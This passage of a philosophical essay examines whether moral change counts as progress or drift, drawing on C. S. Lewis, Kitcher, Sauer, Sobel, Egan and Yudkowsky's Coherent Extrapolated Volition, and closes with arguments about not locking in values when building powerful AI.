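Now suppose that Harris had a standard of his own at −4. Slavery was still wrong by the fixed standard, and its abolition was still an improvement. But the country's distance from his standard grew from 4 to 10. If he called this a decline, he said something true in his own language. He had made no moral mistake that anyone could correct, so his side learned nothing when it lost the war. This kind of improvement will disappoint someone who wants history to consist of people discovering their errors.

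Enslaved people had values too, and few of them needed an argument to see what was wrong with slavery. A historian who treats the slaveholders' outlook as "the standard of the age" leaves out the people who knew slavery most directly.

Whether slaveholders shared our moral standard also affects how much we should distrust our own moral opinions. If they did, then educated people who cared about roughly what we care about lived comfortably with something monstrous, and we may well be doing the same, perhaps to chimpanzees. If they didn't, their example gives us less reason to distrust ourselves, because they weren't failing at what we are trying to do.

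### Advances and innovations

In *The Poison of Subjectivism* (1967), the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis argues that moral progress is impossible without an unchanging moral code. He was replying to critics who had told him that such a code means stagnation. We can get closer to a fixed point, he says, but a train can't progress towards a station that moves along with it. Similarly, a pupil can get a sum more and more nearly right only because the right answer doesn't change.

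This supports a fixed standard of some kind, and C. S. Lewis, a realist, had a particular kind in mind. He said that we can't measure anything unless the measuring rod is independent of the things we measure. A rod taken from our own values meets this condition to the extent that the metre stick in Paris did, because our current opinions and our descendants' opinions can both fail to match it. But our idealised values can't fail to match it, so the rod isn't independent of them, and Lewis would certainly have objected to that.

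C. S. Lewis distinguishes real moral advances from mere innovations, and a defender of the fixed standard can borrow the distinction without his realism. The Stoics and Confucians had a maxim against treating other people in ways you would hate to be treated yourself. Lewis counts the step from that maxim to the Christian "Do as you would be done by" as an advance. Nobody who rejected the old maxim could see any reason to accept the new one, and anybody who accepted the old one would recognise the new one as an extension of it, even if they thought it went too far. He counts Nietzsche's ethics as an innovation because it can appeal only to someone who has already rejected traditional morality.

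Abolition passes this test easily, because anyone who accepted "do as you would be done by" could see what it implied about owning people. So does concern for chimpanzees. Contempt for mercy fails, at least for anyone who starts from values like ours. The test is useful because it depends on what people at the *start* of a change could have recognised, whereas Subhan's random walk seems plausible because we judge everything by the end.

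But it doesn't rule out going too far. McCarthy's ants have extended "do as you would be done by" about as far as anyone could. C. S. Lewis separately warns that supposedly new moralities usually take one traditional maxim, cut it off from the others and make it supreme. Ordinary morality requires us to honour our parents and cherish our children, and if we keep only the duty to our children, we get an ethic in which only posterity counts. The ants have done the same with helping. Whether a society has extended its morality or mutilated it therefore depends on how much weight the other maxims deserve, which we have to decide by moral thinking.

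It is unclear how much authority C. S. Lewis gives to tradition. Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, suggests that on the least controversial reading, Lewis means that we have to trust our moral intuitions provisionally when we argue about morality. At other times Lewis appears to demand absolute loyalty to the whole of traditional morality, which he believed to be much the same everywhere. On that stricter reading, it is hard to see how a reformer could ever drop a traditional rule because it conflicted with the rest. The fixed standard requires only provisional trust, since a person can give up some of her current beliefs on the basis of everything else she cares about.

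Carlsmith is mainly interested in another of C. S. Lewis's fears, that one generation might become powerful enough to decide the values of all later ones. Anyone who takes the possibility of moral progress seriously has a strong reason not to make her current opinions permanent, even though belief in a fixed standard could look like an invitation to do so. If we are at 6 and the standard is at 8, a generation that froze its descendants' values at 6 would guarantee that nobody ever did better.

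### Progress without moral facts

Some philosophers deny that progress needs a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Philip Kitcher's distinction between "progress to" a goal and "progress from" a problem. Wheels have improved enormously since prehistoric times, although there was no perfect wheel to aim for. Kitcher thinks morality is also a kind of technology. Our ancestors lived in small bands that depended on cooperation and kept breaking down because people ignored each other's wishes. He calls these breakdowns altruism failures and thinks people invented rules to prevent them. On his view, morality progresses when it gets better at preventing them.

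Kitcher identifies a problem by starting from somebody's resentment of a practice. He then imagines a conversation among everyone the practice affects, with full information and mutual sympathy. A good solution is one they would all endorse. This account makes no mention of moral truths independent of us, so if it works, realists are wrong to think that progress requires them. It resembles an appeal to idealised values, but adds the requirement of sympathy. Harris could have had full information and no sympathy for black people. Kitcher would have to change Harris's feelings before letting him into the conversation, so the moral conclusion depends heavily on that requirement.

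Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), agrees that progress requires no independent moral facts, but he doubts that problem-solving is enough. We could solve the problem of teenage pregnancy by sterilising every minor, but that would be an atrocity. Whether something counts as a solution therefore depends on what else people value. Sauer also mentions an old rule of retaliation under which a man whose daughter had been raped could have the rapist's daughter raped in return. Societies that now punish only the offender have clearly improved, but it is hard to say what problem they solved, other than that the old rule was wrong. A defender of the fixed standard can say that the daughter had done nothing and that her suffering counts, which Kitcher's account leaves out.

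Sauer's own theory is that societies tend to improve because people copy moral codes selectively. More than eighty medieval cities adopted the laws of Magdeburg, under which a father no longer had to answer for a murder his son had committed. The rule was fairer and deterred murderers better, so the cities had more than one reason to want it. Like Moore's more respectable version of Spencer's view, this is a claim about what tends to spread, and it needs a separate judgement that the results are good. Sauer bases that judgement on shared values. He thinks that people everywhere have the same basic values, and that the usual story of cultures slowly converging from deep disagreement is a myth. C. S. Lewis, whose views differed from Sauer's on nearly everything else, said much the same after reading through an encyclopedia of the world's ethics. If they are right, most slaveholders probably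 shared our standard, although people can share values and still disagree badly about how much each one matters.

Sauer answers the charge of circularity with an analogy to games. If a society of chess players woke up one morning playing poker, it would be arbitrary for them to call chess inferior. Suppose instead that chess suited only some of them, the rest demanded changes, each change pleased more people, and neighbouring societies copied the new rules. The later players would then have a reason to prefer their game that the earlier players could have understood. He thinks moral change has mostly been like this, and that people often abandoned a moral outlook because it failed by its own standards.

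That is a good reply to anyone who imagines us comparing two moralities from no moral standpoint. It also rightly focuses on people's reasons for each step, since a random walk proceeds by small steps too, but without such reasons. But approving of each step doesn't mean approving of the whole change. The players who first asked for one new rule might have been appalled by poker. In the same way, each generation from 6 to 14 could welcome doing a little more for strangers without ever comparing the ants with us.

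## Telling correction from drift

If approval at each step doesn't guarantee improvement, a defender of the fixed standard has to say what does. She appeals to facts and arguments, but other things change people's minds too. A move from 6 to 8 on the scale of help for strangers is supposed to count if reflection would cause it, but not if a drug in the water supply would. She can't define the changes that count as the ones that bring us closer to the standard, because the standard is defined as wherever those changes lead.

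### Four ways to change one's mind

Suppose that four people see nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive, and that a year later all four condemn it. Ana changed her mind when she learned that lobsters feel pain. Ben realised that he had always thought it wrong to hurt animals needlessly and couldn't explain why he made an exception for lobsters. Carla's friend persuaded her that when we can't tell whether a creature suffers, we should treat it as if it does, which had never occurred to her. Dan swallowed a drug that makes him recoil from harm to anything with legs. (A month of films with faked lobster screams might have had the same effect.)

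All four now hold the same opinion, so we can't tell from the opinion whose change was a good one. If boiling lobsters is wrong, even Dan is closer to the standard than he was. But he got closer by luck, since a slightly different drug would have made him enjoy boiling them.

We could ask whether each change depended on the truth. Ana would probably not have changed her mind if lobsters felt nothing, whereas Dan would have. This test works well for facts, but it doesn't help with Carla. To find out whether she would have believed her friend's principle even if it were false, we would need to know what would make it false, and the standard was supposed to settle that.

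A more useful test is to explain to each of them how the change came about. Ana, Ben and Carla can hear the whole story and keep their opinions. The films would lose much of their power once Dan knew that actors had made the screams. The drug might still work on him after he knew about it, and might even make him glad he took it, so we have to ask Dan as he was before the change. This suggests the rule that a change counts as a correction if the person, knowing beforehand how it would work, would have agreed to change her values in that way.

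The rule allows some drugs and excludes some arguments. Someone whose fever makes everything seem hateful would gladly take medicine for it, but few people would agree to let a clever talker wear them down late at night.

But the rule is itself a value. A villager who trusts only his elders would reject any change they hadn't approved, and he would put Carla's friend in the same class as Dan's drug. Two people on LessWrong had a similar disagreement. One said he would send a confused person to LessWrong until she reasoned well enough and then ask her again what she wanted, and the other replied that someone else would send her to church.

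Some parts of the rule are more controversial than others. The villager needs facts as much as anyone, because he can't obey his elders if he is wrong about what they said. He also has some use for consistency, since he can't follow two orders that conflict. Openness to new arguments depends much more on what sort of person one wants to be. A defender can accept all this, because she thinks the standard always included what counts as a good argument. But she then has to admit that the villager, following his own rule, may never agree with her about lobsters.

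### Why idealise at all?

If value is based on our responses, idealising those responses allows people to be wrong about morality. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that without idealising, I am "already as morally discerning as I can possibly be". Enoch asks what entitles someone who holds this view of value to idealise our responses.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument before answering it. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to keep a fresh battery in her watch, because there is a correct time and the watch could miss it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and she would have no such reason to replace it. Similarly, more information can improve our responses if they track a value that is already there. If our responses create the value, it is hard to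 see what the information improves. Enoch concludes that actual desires are the natural choice for a theorist who thinks our responses create value, but that they give hopeless results. Idealised desires give better results, but in his view only someone who believes in independent values has good reason to want those results.

Sobel confines his answer to what is good for a person, and compares it with finding out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. A careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours, keep her about equally hungry throughout, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. None of this presupposes that she has a correct favourite apart from her own response. It makes sure that she is responding to the ice cream. In the same way, a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, and doesn't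 know how unhappy they would be, wants the marriage as she imagines it. Sobel thinks that informed desires are more truly *for* their objects, which gives a subjectivist a reason of her own to prefer them. (Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.)

This seems right about Ana, who had pictured something without feelings being boiled. It fits Carla less well, since she already knew that she couldn't tell whether lobsters suffer. Her friend changed what she thought she should do about her ignorance. Sobel grants that explaining values by our responses is far more contentious outside matters of taste.

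A defender of the fixed standard can compare a person's values to the clocks in a town that defines noon by their average reading. Any one clock can still be slow, which gives its owner a reason to repair it. Likewise, a single opinion can conflict with everything else a person cares about, as Ben's exception for lobsters did. The comparison doesn't explain why the town should overhaul all its clocks at once. For that, the defender has to point out that people already care how they form their values. Most of us don't want to hate anyone because of a lie, whatever the lie is about. Bernard Williams gave a similar reason, that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being well informed, though Sobel rejects it as a justification. This reason carries weight only with people who have that interest, and the villager has less of it than most.

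Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against a theorist who says that our ordinary talk about value is confused and offers an idealised account to replace it. David Lewis offered his theory partly in this spirit. But the fixed standard was supposed to be what "right" has named all along, so a defender who replies this way gives up an important part of the view.

### The order of the arguments

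An early reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts doubted that the arguments would lead even one person to a single conclusion. Which arguments a person came to trust might depend on the order in which she heard them, her mood, or whether she had just had a cup of coffee. The reader asked what we should do if there are several conclusions on which that person might settle, or none.

Sobel raised a related problem for theories that appeal to complete experience. Nobody could learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after trying one she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anybody, and a person can likewise hear an argument for the first time only once.

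The order in which someone hears arguments can affect the view she reaches, and ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. Suppose a woman with no firm opinion about duels hears two arguments. One is that adults may take whatever risks they agree to. The other is that a man who will lose all his friends if he refuses a challenge hasn't freely agreed to anything. If she hears about consent first, she may decide that it matters most and treat the second argument as a reason to stop people from shaming those who refuse, so she ends up in favour of duels without the shame. If she hears about shame first, she may conclude that consent is worth very little where honour is concerned. The argument from consent then doesn't persuade her, and she ends up against duels. She has made no obvious mistake in either case, and she can defend whichever view she reaches.

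The defender can reply that the standard includes only what every acceptable order leads to. Let *E* be the set of views in which the person might settle, one for each order. Then an act is

- permissible if every view in *E* permits it;
- wrong if every view in *E* condemns it;
- neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong if the views in *E* disagree.

This rule may give no answer about duels, but under it killing a wounded opponent is wrong if no order of arguments would lead her to accept it. The result resembles Vallentyne's middle category, with orders of argument in place of people.

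A decade later another reader suggested a looser procedure, in which a thousand copies of one thoughtful man live together in comfort and talk until a large majority of them favours some plan. This would even out small influences, such as a cup of coffee, but the result would still depend on the choice of that man, and somebody would have to decide how large the majority must be.

Either way, the standard may settle fewer questions than we hoped. If a person's reflection could end in almost any view, *E* would contain nearly every view, and hardly anything would be definitely wrong. If her reflection never reached a stable view, there would be no final views to put in *E*, and the defender would have to make do with the opinions she kept returning to.

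### Is convergence assumed?

Different people might also settle on different values, a possibility Carlsmith relied on when he argued that "us" could shrink to one person. A critic on LessWrong who knew the academic literature thought Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism *could* be true in a purely physical universe. But Yudkowsky also seemed to hold that it *is* true, and the critic thought this would require human values to converge strongly as people learned more and resolved their contradictions. The critic could find no argument for such convergence.

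According to another reader, the assumption is that if a culture that practises human sacrifice had our wealth and knowledge, its morality would slowly come to resemble ours, even without outside pressure, and ours would not come to resemble theirs. If this is true, it is good evidence that we are further along a path that both cultures would take. But the reader conceded that this is an empirical question, and nobody in the discussion offered an experiment to test it.

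Others doubted it. Yudkowsky had limited his hopes to people who are "neurologically intact". One reader objected that psychopaths, whom he estimated at about one person in a hundred, may be a stable product of evolution and not a malfunction. Another pointed out that many ordinary people want revenge or have strict ideas about purity, and was not confident that reflection would change them.

A small difference in the effect of each round of reflection would become large over many rounds. Suppose that each round multiplies the distance between two people's values by *r*, so that after *n* rounds the distance is *r*ⁿ times what it was. If *r* is 0.9, about an eighth of the distance remains after 20 rounds. If *r* is 1.1, the distance grows nearly sevenfold. Nobody has measured *r*, and it may well differ between moral questions.

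The critics are right that the posts don't prove convergence, but Yudkowsky claimed somewhat less than they suggest. He wrote that there is much cause to *hope* for overlap among human beings, and reasonable doubt about whether any present disagreement is beyond resolving. In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, a defender of this outlook made a more specific prediction. He expected a lot of convergence on whether it is bad to enslave people, and much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, where people can simply live differently. He also thought that a Catholic and a hedonist would stop disagreeing after enough reflection because, in his view, Catholicism is false and Catholics would find this out, though few Catholics would accept that as evidence of convergence.

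### Could we be fundamentally wrong?

Egan's objection concerns quasi-realism. Quasi-realists start from the view that moral judgements express attitudes, then try to show that we can still speak of moral truth and error. They have to explain what a person means when she says, "I believe that eating meat is permissible, but I might be mistaken." According to Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), the usual explanation, which Simon Blackburn developed, is that she worries that an improvement in her situation, such as more information, would lead her to abandon the belief.

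Andy Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains many of our doubts. But suppose a belief is so basic to her outlook that no improvement would lead her to abandon it. On this account she has nothing left to worry about, so the belief can't be mistaken. If a stranger's basic belief conflicts with hers and would also survive every improvement, she has to say the stranger is wrong. She must therefore think that other people can be fundamentally mistaken about morality but that she can't.

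Part of this carries over to the fixed standard, because idealised values can't be wrong by a standard they fix. If a speaker's own values fix the standard, she is immune to fundamental error, as Egan says, but she isn't if humanity's values fix it. She can then sensibly fear that her own reflection would end in admiration for men who kill wounded opponents, while nearly everyone else's would end in horror. The immunity now belongs to humanity as a whole, which is less smug, though a realist will still think that humanity has no right to it.

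Egan's point about other people carries over less well. If someone's idealised values differ from those that fix what "right" refers to, that person is talking about what is ryght, not what is right, so the defender does not have to say that the person's basic beliefs are false.

Blackburn replied that Egan had confused two claims. The first, which it would be smug to assume, is that my belief is true if nothing *I could recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that my belief is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it, which allows that I might fail to recognise one. This distinction also helps the defender, because the villager may fail to recognise arguments that would count as good by values he holds more deeply than his trust in the elders. But on her view our values also determine what counts as an improvement, so she can't use the distinction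 to suppose that all of us would still be wrong after every improvement.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, replies to Egan that smugness is a vice in how people conduct a disagreement, and that a quasi-realist can avoid it by being as ready to doubt himself as he expects the other person to be.

Yudkowsky had already tried something similar. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building an immensely powerful machine and were afraid of getting its goals wrong, and he resolved to follow that advice himself. Neither side would listen if he told them to become atheists or they told him to implement the Qur'an. He thought each side would instead tell the other to consult wiser versions of themselves, and to include the rest of humanity as well.

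### Coherent extrapolated volition

That advice is the core of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), written four years before Yudkowsky's posts about "right". He thought no programmer was wise enough to write moral rules for such a machine, so he proposed that it work out what human beings would want under better conditions and act on that.

In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred must choose between two boxes. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but he can also be said to want box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what it is. The main clauses of the proposal specify how a person should differ from his present self for this purpose.

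| Clause | What it brings in | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| If we knew more | Facts | Fred would ask for box B |
| Thought faster | More time and skill in thinking | After another week, you would see a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Our wishes about our own character | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody |
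| Had grown up farther together | The influence of other people | We should not ask who Fred would become alone in a padded cell |

Ana's case falls under the first clause, Ben's under the second, and Carla's, with her persuasive friend, under the fourth. The third clause is closest to the rule about agreeing beforehand. It would rule out Dan's drug but might allow a drug that cured Fred of his hatred.

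The word "coherent" refers to agreement. The machine should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and leave options open where it can't predict what people would decide. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might balance a mild, confused one of 60 per cent. The final two clauses apply the procedure to itself. If people would want their wishes extrapolated in a different way, the machine should switch to that way.

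Yudkowsky also measures how far an extrapolated wish is from the person who now exists. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained it to him. At a medium distance he would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance his present self would find it incomprehensible. Suppose that our remote future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake and a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He would listen to a distant "no" much more than to a distant "yes". (Before he finished the paper, he had come to doubt that the first version of the machine should contain such rules, since they might make its design too hard to change.)

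The proposal leaves the central step undefined. The machine takes a complete description of Fred's brain, "does . . . something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Yudkowsky admits that giving a process the right name does not show that it finds Fred's volition, since someone could give the same name to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves.

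The clauses also need interpretation. Yudkowsky later wrote on Arbital that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden". For example, a six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult. Her parents want that for her, and her genes lead her towards it, but extrapolating only her own mind might produce something no parent would recognise. Yudkowsky therefore starts from the wishes of humanity as a whole, which he expects would include letting infants grow up. We can hardly say what would count as growing up without relying on a judgement the infant doesn't share.

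He also concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as we end up in a nice place to live. That may be good enough for someone building a machine, but it is less satisfactory as an account of what "right" names, because the word would then name several standards, or one we had picked by choosing a starting definition.

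### Fixed standard, open opinions

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares argues against making our current moral views permanent, which someone who believes in a fixed standard may be tempted to do. He thinks it would be wrong for a small group that might gain great power over the future by building advanced AI to lock in its own moral opinions, or those of any company, nation or generation. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morals permanent two thousand years ago, and he sees no reason to think that ours are finished. He thinks the group should prevent disaster and then hand the larger questions to some process that allows for moral growth.

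Soares wants the future to be great "on its own terms". A defender of the essay took this to mean that the group should not privilege its present values over other people's, or over the values people would develop if their moral understanding improved. This is a better standard than whether the people of the future will approve of themselves, which the audience in the arena would also meet.

The same reader objected that there is no neutral way to find out what those are. He compared the problem to train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. A passenger who knows only the shared track can continue it in several directions, none of them neutral. He added that uncertainty about morality differs from uncertainty about chess. I can look up the rules of chess, but I could learn everything there is to know about fish and still be unsure whether to care about their suffering.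 He is probably right about both, and he was happy for people to choose a process by their own values. But someone who is unsure which values to follow has a good reason not to make the choice permanent.

We can make that reason more exact. Suppose that people give one of their moral opinions a probability *p* of being correct by the fixed standard. If they make it permanent, *p* is also the chance that later generations have it right. If they leave the question open, later generations may correct the opinion if it is wrong, with probability *c*, or drift away from it if it is right, with probability *d*. The chance that later generations have it right is then

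*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is greater than *p* if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pd*.

| Confidence now (*p*) | Chance of correcting an error (*c*) | Chance of losing a truth (*d*) | Right if permanent | Right if left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 5% | 80% | 86% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 74% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 99% | about 95% |

The second row shows that openness to every kind of change isn't the same as openness to correction. If propaganda is strong enough, people may do better to keep the values they have. The table doesn't account for overconfidence, which matters for the third row, where it seems to favour making our surest opinions permanent. A Roman could have entered 99 per cent for slavery. The table also omits that people can close an open question later but can't reopen one they have closed for good. So a generation has reason to look first for ways to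 raise *c* and lower *d*.

One way to lower *d* would be to let somebody inspect the future and reject it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at what his machine would do and answer yes or no, but he wonders whether the past should have a veto. Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted abolition if it led there. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us too. First reactions are therefore a poor test. We would learn more if the judge could follow the reasons for each change, one at a time, and see whether they persuaded her.

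A recent proposal for guiding powerful AI would build this into how a civilisation changes its values. The AI would protect the conditions that let people keep correcting themselves, including independent critics, a record of each major change and the reasons for it, and a way to undo mistakes. It would not pursue a finished list of values or its own forecast of what we would conclude. People would need far stronger evidence for a change they couldn't reverse. The proposal compares this to flying a rocket to Mars, which is feasible because engineers can correct its course on the way. Unlike a civilisation changing its values, though, the engineers know their destination.

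This has a drawback, which the proposal acknowledges. A detailed code about duels, mercy and lobsters would specify exactly what our descendants should preserve, but any error in it would last, and it might fit their circumstances badly. If we told them only to keep arguing and keep records, they could follow that instruction through almost any change in their values, including a gradual slide into contempt for mercy. A defender of the fixed standard has reason to choose something in between. She might leave questions about the best possible life open, and make it very hard, though not impossible, to repeal the rule against killing a man who is begging for his life.
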